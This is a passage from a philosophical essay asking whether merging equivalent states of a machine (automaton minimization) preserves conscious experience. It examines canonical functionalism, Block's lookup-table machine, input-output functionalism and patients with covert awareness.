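### Which implemented machine counts

If the patient's brain implements both M and M*, we still need to know which of them fixes her experience, and more data about the brain would not necessarily tell us. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025), which follows Chalmers and Scheutz in treating computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation, recommends artificial systems as a test bed because we can observe and experiment on them as much as our computing power allows. But even a complete list of the automata that a system implements would not show which of them matters to experience. Shagrir's *Computation, implementation,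 cognition* makes the problem more pressing by arguing that the laws of nature allow one system to implement different complex automata simultaneously.

One answer is that experience depends on the finest-grained machine the system implements. That machine includes every internal difference, so this answer allows that the patient might feel the alternation between two redundant states. But a description of the brain in terms of atoms is finer than one in terms of neurons, and if the finest description determines experience, replacing neurons with silicon chips would change the machine that matters. Few functionalists would accept that. They need a level that is fine but still coarser than atoms, and Chalmers suggests that for the brain it is probably the level of neurons or higher.

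Some theorists propose that a system's own dynamics determine the level of detail at which to describe it. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) distinguish three tasks in describing a system. The observer is free to choose labels for its states, such as "red". Choosing its boundary, its variables and the permitted interventions requires theory, and experiments can show that a choice was bad. Once those choices are made, a mathematical criterion applied to the system's transitions can identify the relevant level of detail.

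One such criterion, which Ma and Kanai take from the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, is effective information. It measures, in bits, how much information a system's present state gives about its next one when the present state is chosen at random, with equal probability for each. The eight-state tollbooth scores 3 bits, because each state leads to a different successor, while the four-state version scores 2. The unmerged machine therefore ranks higher on this criterion.

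Noise can reverse the result, so that the minimal machine has higher effective information. A faulty controller might have one state in which the barrier stays up permanently and three in which it is down, with each coin sending it from any of those three to one of the same three at random. The uncertainty about the next state is 2 bits overall, and knowing the present state still leaves an average of about 1.19 bits, so the four-state description scores about 0.81. Merging the three equivalent states gives a machine with two states, each of which always leads back to itself, and this machine scores 1 bit.

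Ma and Kanai acknowledge that different criteria can select different levels in the same system. Integrated information theory, for example, selects the level at which a system's cause-effect structure is greatest. Under such criteria, the choice of level doesn't depend on an observer's labels, but someone still has to show that one of these criteria tracks experience.

Another answer is that experience depends on the coarsest machine sufficient to produce the system's behaviour. Chalmers formulates a principle of this kind for cognition. If a system implements two automata, F and G, that are each sufficient to produce its behaviour, and G implements F, then the system has its cognitive properties because it implements F, and whatever G adds is irrelevant. For simple automata, applying this principle repeatedly leads to the minimal machine. If the principle also covers experience, the patient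 keeps hers. Chalmers uses this result, which he does not endorse, to show that a functionalist who wants to avoid behaviourism must reject either the principle or the idea that simple automata are the basis of the mind.

The principle is attractive because scientists often ignore details that make no difference to what they want to explain. But "suffices" is ambiguous. If it means "suffices for the behaviour", the principle assumes that a detail with no effect on behaviour has no effect on experience, which an opponent of preservation denies. If it means "suffices for the experience", the opponent can agree and say that the coarsest sufficient machine is M. For systems with parts, "the coarsest machine" also does not always pick out a single organization. For example, the two-cell counters that go through 00, 01, 10, 11 and 00, 01, 11, 10 have equally few states, but they are different CSAs.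 In the first, one cell flips with every coin regardless of the other. In the second, the next value of each cell depends only on the other cell.

A third possibility is that each machine determines its own experience. Chalmers suggests ascribing minds to pairs of a system and a CSA it implements, since one computer could run two independent intelligent programs. On this view, the patient would have one experience from implementing M and another from implementing M*, and the operation would end only the first.

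The analogy with two programs is weak, though. An engineer can stop one independent program and leave the other running, but nobody can stop M* while M continues, because every transition of M is also a transition of M*. The view also multiplies experiences. Suppose a controller contains ten independent idle counters that don't affect its outputs. Each can be included or ignored, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 machines with the same behaviour. If every machine of the right kind had its own experience, a brain with a few idle circuits would have many experiences, all expressed in the same words. A defender could reply that machines share a single experience if they differ only in how finely they describe the same process. But if M and M* would each fix a different experience, the defender has to say what the shared one is like, and so must again choose between the finest and the coarsest machine.

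*From Maps to Metabolism* rejects all three answers on the grounds that any organizational criterion, however closely it follows a system's physical causes, picks out an abstract type that physically different systems can share. But metabolism is also such a type, since bacteria and whales both metabolize, so abstractness alone can't be the problem for a theory that ties consciousness to metabolism. The objection needs the further claim that living processes matter to consciousness in a way that causal organization does not.

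## Canonical functionalism, on which experience belongs to the minimal machine

A functionalist who accepts that one brain can implement many machines has to say which machine determines the brain's experience. In *Canonical Functionalism* (May 2026), Kanai and Ma choose the minimal one. Their paper makes the fullest case that merging redundant states preserves experience. On their view, the distinctions that merging removes never contributed to experience.

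### The thesis

Kanai and Ma call the minimal machine of a system S its canonical functional structure and write it as

Can(S) = R/~,

where R is the set of states that S can reach from its start state, and "/~" means that equivalent states in R count as one. They acknowledge that the construction is standard in automata theory. What they add is the proposal that a functionalist theory of consciousness should be a theory about Can(S).

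Let C(S, x) stand for the facts about consciousness when S is in state x, including whether S is conscious, its level of consciousness, and the quality and content of its experience. The paper's central claim is that if state x of system S and state y of system T have the same complete future behaviour, then

C(S, x) = C(T, y).

Philosophers call this a supervenience claim, meaning that there can be no difference in consciousness without a difference in possible future behaviour. The claim implies that minimization preserves experience. For any inputs, the minimal machine started from [x] gives the same outputs as S started from x, so C(Can(S), [x]) = C(S, x). If the patient is in pain in state x before the surgery, her rebuilt brain in state [x] has pain that feels the same.

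Kanai and Ma also state a weaker version, on which systems with isomorphic canonical structures can't differ in consciousness. Suppose two machines will respond identically to everything from now on, but one of them began in a test mode, with a siren sounding, to which it can never return. Only that machine's canonical structure includes the siren state, so the weaker version, unlike the state-by-state version, allows the two machines to differ in their present experience. The patient keeps her experience on either version, because her old and new brains have the same canonical structure as well as the same future behaviour.

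Kanai and Ma do not say which canonical structures are conscious, and they end by calling this the deepest open question for functionalists. They do not claim to show that functionalism is true, or that an AI system is conscious because it talks fluently about itself. They also restrict C to functional properties, so someone who thinks that part of experience is not functional can accept all the mathematics and still deny that the patient keeps that part. They allow for an "appropriately enriched" structure in case something like timing or metabolism matters. Their case for preservation therefore holds only if functionalism is true and the minimal machine needs no enrichment.

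### A counter that nothing reads

The four-state parity machine, which reports whether it has received an even or odd number of ones, shows what kind of thing Kanai and Ma consider irrelevant to experience. An engineer could build it from two memory cells, p and z:

| State | p | z | Output | Next state after a zero | Next state after a one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | Even | b | c |
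| b | 0 | 1 | Even | a | d |
| c | 1 | 0 | Odd | d | a |
| d | 1 | 1 | Odd | c | b |

A one flips p and leaves z alone, while a zero flips z and leaves p alone. If i is the input, and ⊕ is addition with the rule that 1 ⊕ 1 = 0, then

next p = p ⊕ i,

next z = z ⊕ i ⊕ 1.

The output depends only on p, but if the machine starts in a, z also records whether the number of zeros so far is even or odd, just as p does for ones. For example, the inputs 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 take the machine from a through b, d, b and a to b, where p = 0 and z = 1, matching the two ones and three zeros in the input. States a and b differ only in z, and so do c and d. Merging each pair leaves two states, Even and Odd, and the machine no longer tracks zeros.

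The two counters work equally well, but p is wired to the output and z isn't wired to anything. If the engineer moved the wire from p to z, a would become equivalent to c, and b to d, so minimization would delete the counter of ones instead. According to canonical functionalism, if such a machine were part of a conscious system, the counter without the wire would contribute nothing to the experience.

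That may seem reasonable for an idle counter, but the engineer could also build the same four-state machine so that it uses its count of zeros. One cell, r, flips on every zero, and another, t, flips on every input. The output is "odd" when r and t differ, because the number of ones is the total number of inputs minus the number of zeros. States a, b, c and d are now the cell values 00, 11, 01 and 10. If r jams, the output goes wrong. Yet the state table is unchanged, so a and b are still equivalent and the minimal machine still has no count of zeros. Canonical functionalism treats both circuits alike, although the count of zeros is idle in one and helps to produce every output in the other.

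### The argument and its premises

Kanai and Ma do not number the steps of their reasoning, but it amounts to this:

1. What makes a mental state the state it is, is its causal role.
2. A causal role consists entirely of possible future behaviour.
3. Equivalent states have the same possible future behaviour.
4. Therefore, equivalent states are the same mental state, and merging them changes no mental state.

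Premise 3 is true by definition once the inputs and outputs are fixed. Premise 1 is functionalism, which Kanai and Ma assume. Chalmers would reject this premise for experiences, because he thinks a state is an experience because of how it feels, not what it does. But the argument would also work if experience were tied to causal role only by a law of nature, like the one in Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance. States with the same role would still feel the same.

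Premise 2 is the doubtful one because it mentions only behaviour. Kanai and Ma themselves introduce functionalism as a view that also counts relations to other internal states, as does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block describes how functionalists amended the behaviourists' view of mental states as dispositions to act. On the amended view, a mental state disposes someone to act and to enter further mental states, given both her inputs and her other mental states.

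Kanai and Ma argue that their view isn't behaviourism because it concerns what a system would do under every possible input, not just what it actually does. This doesn't distinguish it from behaviourism as Block describes it, because behavioural dispositions already include what someone would do in situations that never arise.

Their better reply is that the minimal machine also has internal states, and keeps the transitions between them. Suppose we count two states as the same mental state exactly when they have the same output and every input takes them to the same mental state. This rule mentions other mental states, as functionalism requires, and the minimal machine satisfies it. But the original parity machine satisfies it too. The rule holds if a and b are one mental state and c and d are another. It also holds if all four are different mental states, because a zero takes a to b and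 b to a, which are different by assumption. So the rule doesn't determine whether there are two mental states or four.

Kanai and Ma in effect choose the answer with the fewest states. Hilary Putnam's early functionalism, which they describe as identifying a psychological state with a position in a machine's table, fits the other answer at least as well. A zero always moves the machine to a different state in the four-state table, but never does in the two-state table. So a and b may have the same role without either having the role of the merged state, Even. In that case, the equivalence of a and b would not imply that merging them leaves their role unchanged.

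Premise 2 has a second gap. The mental states in Block's account are things like beliefs and desires, and a person has many of them at once, whereas a state of a simple automaton is the condition of the whole system at a moment. Block reports the old objection to behaviourism that a desire for a goal can't be a disposition to do whatever achieves it, because the person may not know what would achieve it. Whole-system states help canonical functionalism with this objection because they include both the desire and the knowledge, so two people who want the same thing but know different things are in different states.

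But a table of whole states can't show how a desire and a belief combine to cause an action, just as the parity machine's table can't show whether r and t combine to produce the output. A functionalist who cares about such combinations will say that the count of zeros has a causal role in the second circuit and loses it when the engineer replaces both cells with one, so she will reject premise 2. Kanai and Ma moved towards this position within weeks, in their June 2026 revision, which also counts effects inside the system.

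### Observer-independence

Much of the appeal of canonical functionalism comes from a separate debate about whether what a system computes depends on an observer's interpretation. Ma and Kanai cite an example from Alexander Lerchner, who argues that computation can't produce consciousness. The same sequence of voltages can be read as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony or as stock-market prices, depending on the labels someone chooses. If a system were conscious only under a certain reading, its consciousness would depend on who was reading it.

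The minimal machine avoids this problem. Once the inputs and outputs are fixed, the system's responses determine which states merge. Whether a state is called "red" or "seven" makes no difference. And since the minimal machine is unique, the functionalist can assign the experience to one machine even though a brain implements many.

This is a good reply to Lerchner, but it does not favour the minimal machine over the original. A zero flips cell z whatever anyone calls it. Ma and Kanai similarly argue that the label "1" is a convention, but whether a given voltage opens a transistor's gate is not. The four-state machine's transitions are as independent of observers as the two-state machine's. The minimal machine differs in that someone with access only to inputs and outputs could in principle work out its structure. A further argument is needed to show that experience depends only on what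 such a person could work out.

### The comparison with computational mechanics

Kanai and Ma also note that physicists have a similar construction. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, look for the simplest model that predicts a random process as well as possible. They group two histories together if both give the same probabilities for everything that could happen next. They call each group a causal state, and the causal states and their transitions form the ε-machine. They prove that the ε-machine is the unique model of its kind. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) explains that it is minimal in the sense that its states store less information than those of any other equally good model.

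A standard example is a random string of zeros and ones that never has two zeros in a row. After a one, both digits are equally likely, and after a zero, a one must follow. Only the last digit helps to predict the rest, so all possible histories fall into two causal states.

The analogy with the minimal machine is close, since both constructions ignore differences that don't affect the future. Kanai and Ma note, among other differences, that ε-machines mainly describe processes that unfold on their own, while canonical structures describe systems that respond to inputs. This gap is narrower than they suggest, because Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, had already extended the method to systems with inputs, calling the result the ε-transducer. The parity machine's ε-transducer would have the same two states as the minimal machine.

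This convergence shows that the minimal machine is a natural object, and that something like it exists for noisy systems such as brains. It is weaker evidence about experience, because the ε-machine was designed for prediction. Shalizi and Crutchfield justify it with Occam's razor, the principle of not using more than a task requires, and they say their work involves causality only in an "extremely weak sense", as one kind of event regularly following another. If the parity machine receives random digits for a long time, it spends a quarter of its time in each of its four states, so its state carries 2 bits of information, while the minimal machine's state carries only 1. Someone who sees only the inputs and outputs has no reason to posit the extra bit, but a technician who has opened the case and watched z flip can't use Occam's razor to conclude that z doesn't exist.

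### Merging one pair at a time

Someone who gives up premise 2 might still try to argue that minimization preserves experience by adapting Chalmers's fading-qualia argument to a series of state mergers. Chalmers does not make this adaptation himself.

The series needs small steps, but merging one pair of states usually seems to require merging others. If the surgeon merges a and b in the parity machine, a one should take the merged state to both c and d. Because c and d are equivalent, she can pick either. Picking c gives her a three-state machine that still reports correctly whether the number of ones is even or odd. In this halfway machine, zeros switch the state between c and d while the number of ones is odd, and leave it unchanged while the number is even.

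She can make the change continuous. Suppose a zero flips z with probability q and otherwise leaves it unchanged. At q = 1, this is the original machine. At q = 0, a machine that starts in a visits only a and c, so it behaves internally like the minimal machine. The outputs are the same for every q, because chance only decides between equivalent states.

If a brain has many redundant states and its fully merged version has no experience, then the experience must either vanish suddenly or fade somewhere in the series. If it vanishes suddenly, a single merger, or a tiny turn of the surgeon's dial, can end a rich conscious life. If it fades, there is a halfway patient who, like Joe, praises bright red uniforms but sees only pale pink. No question could get her to say otherwise, because equivalence covers every possible question. If we find it incredible that a thoughtful, attentive person could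 be so wrong about her own experience, we should conclude that it did not fade.

Chalmers's own argument does not establish this, because he keeps the fine-grained organization fixed, so there is no change in functioning to explain a change in experience. He finds nothing odd about experience fading when someone falls asleep, since functioning changes too. Merging resembles falling asleep in this one respect, because it changes the brain's functioning, although it does not change the patient's behaviour.

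The adapted argument's force depends on what the patient is supposed to lose. If she loses the red of the uniforms, which she talks about constantly, she becomes wrong about her experience, much as Joe would be. The defender can also say that she, like Joe, cannot form a new belief that her colours are fading, since merging removes distinctions between states and adds none that could encode that belief.

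Suppose instead that she loses a felt alternation that came from a hidden counter like z. She could never mention it, even before the surgery. Nothing she says afterwards is false, and any private belief about the alternation that depended on the same counter disappears along with the experience. Her experience and her judgments about it don't conflict, so the argument gives no reason to think that the alternation survives.

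Even the argument about the red uniforms weakens as the series continues. Chalmers accepts that people can be badly wrong about their experience when their reasoning is impaired, as with blind patients who insist they can see. He rules this out for Joe because Joe's mechanisms work as well as the original's. The halfway patient talks just as sensibly as Joe, but the surgeon may have merged away some of the internal steps by which she used to reach her judgments. An opponent can say that by some point in the series she no longer reasons and only produces the right words. The defender can't answer by pointing to her conversation, because it would be the same either way.

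### Differences that could never show

The remaining objection to the claim that minimization preserves experience is that two experiences might differ even though nothing a person could do would ever reveal the difference. For example, state a might feel warm and state b might feel cool in a system that reports only parity. Merging the two states would then destroy at least one of these feelings.

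In this example, Chalmers's principle gives the functionalist a strong reply. Suppose one copy of the parity machine is in state a and another is in state b. If we swap the values 0 and 1 of cell z in the description of one copy, it matches the description of the other in every part and transition. The copies are therefore functional isomorphs in corresponding states, and by Chalmers's principle they have the same experience. So someone who insists on the fine-grained organization and rejects premise 2 should still deny that a feels different from b. She could still think that both states involve a sense of change that Even would lack.

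The reply does not cover all redundant states. In the prime-testing machine, a state near the start of the calculation has many more steps ahead of it than a state near the end. The two states are equivalent, but no relabelling of the machine turns one into the other.

For such cases, the functionalist has to reply more generally that if experiences could differ without any possible effect on behaviour, we could not trust even our ordinary reports that our experience is steady. Chalmers makes this point about physical details. Molecules in the brain change constantly while its functions stay the same, so if those details affected how things feel, red and blue might be "dancing" before our eyes all the time. The functionalist can add that redundant states probably also change from moment to moment. We assume that our experience isn't flickering unnoticed, and the simplest explanation is that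 such changes don't affect it.

An opponent can accept this about molecules without accepting it about redundant states. Chalmers says the only principled place to draw the line is at the level of function, and z has a function in the ordinary sense because it counts zeros. Kanai and Ma ask anyone who denies that the canonical structure is enough to name the further property that matters. The opponent can easily name one, such as the internal activity that merging removes. But she has no evidence that this activity is felt, and no experiment that relies on the patient's reports could provide it.

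## If minimization always preserves experience, behaviour alone fixes experience

If merging redundant states never changes any machine's experience, then a machine's inner workings matter to its experience only through the behaviour they produce. This follows because the minimal machine for a given behaviour is unique, so all machines with that behaviour reduce to the same one. Many people who would readily accept that merging redundant states preserves experience will not want to accept this consequence.

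### The proof

Let E(S) be the experience that a machine S has after some given sequence of inputs, with "none" as one possible value, and let S* be its minimal machine. The proof needs two assumptions:

1. Minimization preserves experience, so E(S) = E(S*) for every deterministic machine S.
2. Isomorphic machines have the same experience.

Take any two deterministic machines S and T that give the same output after every sequence of inputs. Their minimal machines are isomorphic, so E(S*) = E(T*) by the second assumption. Therefore

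E(S) = E(S*) = E(T*) = E(T).

So machines with the same behaviour have the same experience, however they work inside. This view is input-output functionalism. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) calls a similar view "shallow functionalism" and contrasts it with the view Putnam introduced in 1967, that mental states depend on deeper internal functions.

Conversely, if behaviour fixes experience, minimization preserves it, because S and S* behave identically. Given the second assumption, unrestricted preservation and input-output functionalism are therefore equivalent.

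The proof uses preservation in both directions, going down from S to S* by merging states and then up from T* to T by splitting them. The surgeon's operation only merges states, so someone might hold the weaker principle that minimization never removes or alters an existing experience. This principle allows T to have no experience even though T* has some. It implies that conscious machines with the same behaviour have the same experience, but not that every machine with that behaviour is conscious.

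The weaker principle has its own difficulty. T already implements T* as a simple automaton, so if T is unconscious and a purpose-built T* is conscious, implementing T* is not enough for the experience. A defender of the weaker principle then has to say what else the purpose-built machine has that T lacks.

Putnam reached a similar conclusion in a different way in *Representation and Reality* (1988). He argued that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton with those inputs and outputs, and concluded that "'functionalism', if it were correct, would imply behaviorism!" As Shagrir explains, computational theories of mind were supposed to improve on behaviourism by taking into account the algorithm that connects inputs to outputs. But if a system implements every algorithm that could connect them, two systems with the same inputs and outputs can't differ in their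 algorithms.

Chalmers requires reliable transitions, and most systems with the right behaviour would not have them for every automaton with that behaviour, so Putnam's argument usually fails. The proof above instead uses minimization, which Putnam does not mention. It allows S and T to implement quite different machines, and relies on the premise that minimization preserves experience to show that this difference does not affect experience.

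Chalmers noted in 2012 that people who reject behaviourism will also reject the claim that computing a certain function is sufficient for a mind. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* emphasizes that many different algorithms can compute the same function. If minimization always preserves experience, how a system computes its function makes no difference to its experience. It doesn't follow that experience is nothing but a disposition to behave, as a strict behaviourist would say, since a law of nature could link the two.

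### A machine that looks up every answer

The standard test case for such views is a machine from Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), designed to behave intelligently without being intelligent. It can hold any typed conversation that lasts up to an hour. For each possible opening remark, programmers store one sensible reply, perhaps the one Block's Aunt Bertha would give. For each possible response to that reply, they store another, and so on to the end of the hour. During a conversation, the machine only finds its place in this tree of replies and prints the stored one.

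Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He estimates that an hour's conversation might involve 100 sentences, each chosen from 10^15 meaningful ones, which gives 10^1500 possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. But the machine only has to be logically possible for his argument, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

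Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, not experience. Still, many people who accept his verdict will find it at least as hard to believe that the machine feels anything. Chalmers finds it troubling that even an infinite lookup table might be as conscious as a person.

The parity task, in which a machine reports whether it has received an even or odd number of ones, shows what minimization does to a table. A table for strings of up to three digits has a separate state for every possible history. That is 1 for the empty history, 2 for one digit, 4 for two and 8 for three, or 15 in all. Suppose that after the third digit, the table ignores any further input and keeps showing its last answer. Each group of histories below then becomes one state:

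| Digits so far | Output "even" | Output "odd" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the empty history | none |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 00, 11 | 01, 10 |
| 3 | 000, 011, 101, 110 | 001, 010, 100, 111 |

The table's 15 states merge into seven, whereas the ordinary parity machine has a minimal machine with two. The table keeps more because it stops reading after three digits. The histories 0 and 00 both give the output "even", but two more 1s distinguish them. After 0, the table reaches 011 and shows "even". After 00, it reaches 001 and ignores the last digit, so it shows "odd". States that can still read different numbers of digits are therefore not equivalent.

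A table for n digits has 2^(n+1) − 1 states, which minimization merges into 2n + 1. For 100 digits, about 2.5 × 10^30 states become 201. The merged machine tracks only whether the number of ones so far is even or odd and how many digits remain, instead of listing every history.

A table merges into two states only if it never ends, either because it is infinite or because its last row leads back to an earlier one. Block suggests a similar loop for conversation. If human memory can't hold more than 200 years of talk, the programmers could write strings that loop back to their beginnings after 1,000 years.

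### What the table shows about the surgery

Someone who thinks that tables have no experience might hope to reconcile this view with unrestricted preservation by appealing to the tables' finite length. A one-hour table does not have the same complete behaviour as Aunt Bertha, who can keep talking into the second hour, so the proof does not show that they have the same experience.

But suppose someone fits Bertha with a device that will stop her brain after an hour, and treats every way of removing it as outside the interface. If she is a deterministic machine, some table now has the same complete behaviour as Bertha with her device. By the proof, they have the same experience. If the table has none, neither does Bertha, so she lost her experience when the device was fitted, an hour before it did anything to her brain, which is hard to believe. Chalmers similarly asks whether a human being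 with a finite lifetime is any better off than a finite table.

So anyone who thinks that Bertha is conscious for that hour and the table is not must reject one of the proof's two assumptions. But this does not show that the surgeon would harm her patient. We can get from Bertha to the table by merging her redundant states, rebuilding the machine out of the table's materials, and then splitting its states until each history has its own. Her experience could disappear at any stage. If it disappears only during the rebuilding or the splitting, surgery that merges states in living tissue is safe.

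Whether this is plausible depends on why the table lacks experience. Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* describes a version of Block's machine that runs on spreadsheets. Each row of a sheet lists an input, the output it should produce, and the number of the sheet to open next. This is a way of writing down an automaton, with one sheet for each state, so the minimal machine can be written the same way with fewer sheets. If the table has no experience because it only looks things up, a surgeon who replaced a patient's brain with a minimal machine in this form would leave the patient with no experience either. This objection would not apply to a surgeon who removed a few idle neurons and kept the rest.

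Kanai and Ma accept that a table containing every possible future behaviour would have the same canonical structure as the system it copies. They don't conclude that it would be conscious, but their challenge to name a further property that matters applies to anyone who denies that the table would be conscious. Block's answer is that the table's information processing lacks "richness", though he admits he can't say much about what this is.

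### Arguments for and against input-output functionalism

Pelczar accepts that the spreadsheet machine would be conscious, with experience indistinguishable from a human being's. On his view, what matters is how the brain's output neurons depend on the earlier states of its input neurons, not the wiring between them. He argues this first for beliefs and other cognitive properties, then for experience.

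One of Pelczar's arguments about cognition is causal. We ordinarily take beliefs to be the direct causes of the behaviour we treat as evidence of belief. The direct causes of that behaviour are the brain's input-output properties, so those properties are our cognitive properties. An opponent can reply that beliefs are instead found in the inner processes that produce the input-output properties. Pelczar grants this is possible, but says the opponent then has to explain why the inner processes are necessary.

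Pelczar considers and rejects several explanations. One is that the table is static because its responses were all written in advance. He points out that the open sheet still depends on past inputs, so the machine's dispositions change with its history. He adds that he would still have a mind even if a demon had written down all his brain's possible dispositions before he was born.

Another explanation is that intelligence requires efficiency, and searching such an enormous table is far too inefficient. Pelczar replies that an inefficient brain might still think, just as an animal that uses a lot of energy to keep warm still regulates its temperature. Block, who takes the opposite side, also doubts the efficiency explanation. He describes a computer that mimics a person by calculating what every neuron would do. It doesn't have to search an explosively growing tree, but he thinks it is arguably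 unintelligent too.

For experience, Pelczar adapts Chalmers's switching argument. Blocky has an ordinary brain, except that a spreadsheet program has replaced his visual cortex. A switch swaps the program for a natural visual cortex that sends the same signals to the rest of his brain. Suppose Blocky's colour experience differs between the two. Flipping the switch repeatedly would then make his colours change back and forth. But flipping it leaves his input-output properties unchanged, so if these fix his beliefs, he continues to believe that his colours are steady. Pelczar thinks a sane, sober person could not be so wrong about sudden, dramatic changes in his experience. He concludes that the colours do not change, and that the program gives Blocky the same visual experience as the natural cortex.

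This is a good argument when only one region is replaced. Even someone who rejects Pelczar's account of belief may think that Blocky judges his colours with the rest of his brain, which the switch doesn't change. The argument also supports a limited form of the surgery. If the surgeon merges states of the visual cortex whose differences never affect the rest of the brain, the patient has as much reason as Blocky to trust her belief that nothing has changed.

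The argument weakens as spreadsheets replace more of the brain. Once they have replaced all of it, no natural tissue is left to make the judgement. The claim that the resulting machine believes its colours are steady then rests entirely on Pelczar's argument that input-output properties fix belief, which his opponents reject.

According to *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026), lookup tables have minimal potential for consciousness. The paper argues that if reading out stored responses were sufficient for experience, sending a chat to two monitors would have the strange consequence of duplicating the subject of the experience. This is a problem for theories that attach experience to the readout. An input-output functionalist who attaches it to the whole machine can reply that there is still only one machine, whose output appears in two places.

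*Behaviorism and psychologism* defends behaviourism differently, by arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, Block's machine doesn't behave like an intelligent person. This may be a fair reply to his example, but it doesn't affect the proof, which applies only to machines whose complete behaviour is the same.

### Ways to escape the dilemma

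The simplest response is to accept the conclusion, as Pelczar does. This makes tables conscious, and it also has consequences for people. Putnam imagined "super-super-spartans", who feel pain but have no disposition to show it. If no possible input could bring out the difference between one who is in pain and one who is not, an input-output functionalist has to say that their experience is the same. Paralysis is less of a problem for Pelczar, because he places the input-output boundary at the surface of the brain, not the body. A paralysed woman's output neurons can still respond normally even if her muscles don't.

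Someone who finds this consequence unacceptable can deny that isomorphic machines must have the same experience. *From Maps to Metabolism*, which ties consciousness to a living metabolism, takes this position. The silicon table could then lack experience even though it has the same minimal machine as Bertha.

This gives up the functionalist idea that the same organization in another material would produce the same mind. It may not be enough to exclude tables, either. Suppose someone grew Block's table out of living neurons. If minimization preserves experience in all living systems, and isomorphic living systems have the same experience, the same proof implies that the living table is as conscious as Bertha. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of the metabolic view must say either that some living systems with isomorphic minimal machines differ in experience, or that some mergers in living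 tissue change experience.

A functionalist can instead claim that experience is preserved only by mergers that respect a machine's division into parts. An engineer may then merge two values of a single part if the outputs and the other parts never depend on which of the two it has, but may not merge whole states in ways that ignore this division. Merging the values of a two-valued memory cell amounts to removing the cell. This restriction fits Chalmers's view that simple automata are the wrong basis for a theory of mind.

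The two parity circuits show how this blocks the proof. In the first, nothing reads cell z, so the engineer can remove it and keep only cell p. In the second, the output depends on both r and t, so she can't remove either. The circuits behave identically, but the smallest permitted version of the first has one cell, and that of the second has two. These smallest versions are not isomorphic as systems of parts, so the middle step of the proof, E(S*) = E(T*), no longer follows.

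A drawback of this restriction is that the result depends on what counts as a part. If the engineer treats r and t as one part with four values, she may merge those values after all. A theory of the brain would therefore have to specify whether the brain's parts are neurons, groups of neurons or something else. The restriction also doesn't protect inner processes that never affect an output. The engineer may still remove every part of the prime-testing machine that always outputs zero, because no output depends on any of them.

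Minimization preserves the prime tester's calculation only if the calculation itself counts as something the machine does. This suggests counting more things as outputs, as Kanai and Ma do in their June 2026 revision. For example, they count how altering a system's model of itself changes its confidence, memory and action. The proof still works, but "behaviour" now includes these internal responses. A table without such a self-model behaves differently from Bertha in this wider sense, even if it gives the same answers.

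On this reply, whether minimization preserves experience depends on which internal responses count. If too few count, some table will again match Bertha. If every physical detail counts, no two states of her brain are equivalent, and minimization preserves her experience only because it merges no states.

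## Which inputs and outputs decide that a state is redundant

An engineer can change which of a machine's states are redundant without altering the machine, by changing which inputs and outputs count. In the tollbooth controller with the halved toll, the eight states merge into four if the barrier is the only output. If nothing counts as an output, no test can distinguish any two states, so all eight merge into one. If the engineer connects a lamp to each of the three memory cells and counts the lamps as outputs, every state produces a different pattern and none merge.

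The same extremes exist for every machine. With no outputs, a human brain and a thermostat each minimize to a machine with one state. A brain has no redundant states if every internal variable counts as an output.

Adding an input or an output can split a group of equivalent states but can't join two groups, because states that agree on a list of tests also agree on any part of that list. Inputs matter as much as outputs. For example, if a woman is silently counting to ten, nobody can ask her what number she has reached, and the counting doesn't affect anything she does later, then her states at three and at seven are equivalent.

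Kanai and Ma's uniqueness theorem therefore gives one minimal machine for each interface, so the same brain can have more than one. A functionalist who ties the patient's experience to the minimal machine, as they proposed in May 2026, needs a reason to prefer one interface to the others.

### A second mind with no outputs

Suppose a technician builds a machine that contains two complete minds. Both receive the same inputs and neither affects the other, but only one of them, the speaking mind, has a connection to the machine's outputs. The state of the whole machine is a pair (x, y), where x is the state of the speaking mind and y is the state of the silent one. An input i takes this pair to (δ(x, i), δ′(y, i)), where δ and δ′ are the two minds' transition functions, and the output is o(x). After any input sequence w, the output is therefore

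b((x, y), w) = o(δ*(x, w)).

The silent mind's state y does not appear on the right-hand side, so (x, y) and (x, y′) are equivalent for any y and y′. Merging them leaves only the minimal machine of the speaking mind. If the speaking mind had 1,000 states and the silent one had a million, minimization would reduce up to a billion combined states to at most 1,000, and the silent mind's thoughts and feelings, if any, would be gone. If the technician moved the output wires to the silent mind, minimization would delete the originally speaking mind instead.

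Adding an exact copy of the speaking mind that runs in step with it would add no states to merge, just as the elevator's duplicate record adds none. But an engineer could still build the resulting machine with one mind instead of two.

If only effects on the outside world count as outputs, the silent mind has no outputs, so its minimal machine has one state even if we minimize it separately from the other mind. A defender of preservation could argue for minimizing them separately because two minds that never interact are two systems, and that seems right. But to keep more than one state, the defender also has to count the signals inside the silent mind as outputs, or count reconnecting its wires as a possible input.

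The defender could instead accept that the silent mind has no experience. But then a technician could end a mind's experience by permanently cutting its output wires, even if everything inside it went on as before. Some brain injuries cut off a person's output in a similar way.

### Patients who cannot show their experience

People in a vegetative state are awake but do nothing that shows awareness. *Consensus on covert awareness* recounts a 2006 report in which researchers asked a young woman with this diagnosis to imagine playing tennis. Her brain activity on functional MRI resembled that of healthy volunteers. In a later study of 54 patients with little or no sign of awareness, five succeeded at the task, and one patient used imagined movement and spatial imagery to answer yes-or-no questions about their own life.

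Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, looked for such responses in 353 patients at six centres. Examiners assessed each patient's behaviour at the bedside. Within a week of the bedside assessment, researchers gave the patient commands such as "imagine opening and closing your hand" while recording brain activity with functional MRI, EEG (electrodes on the scalp), or both. Of the 241 patients who followed no commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) responded in the recordings. Of these 241, 140 also showed no other signs of awareness, such as following things with their eyes, and 28 of those 140 (20%) responded.

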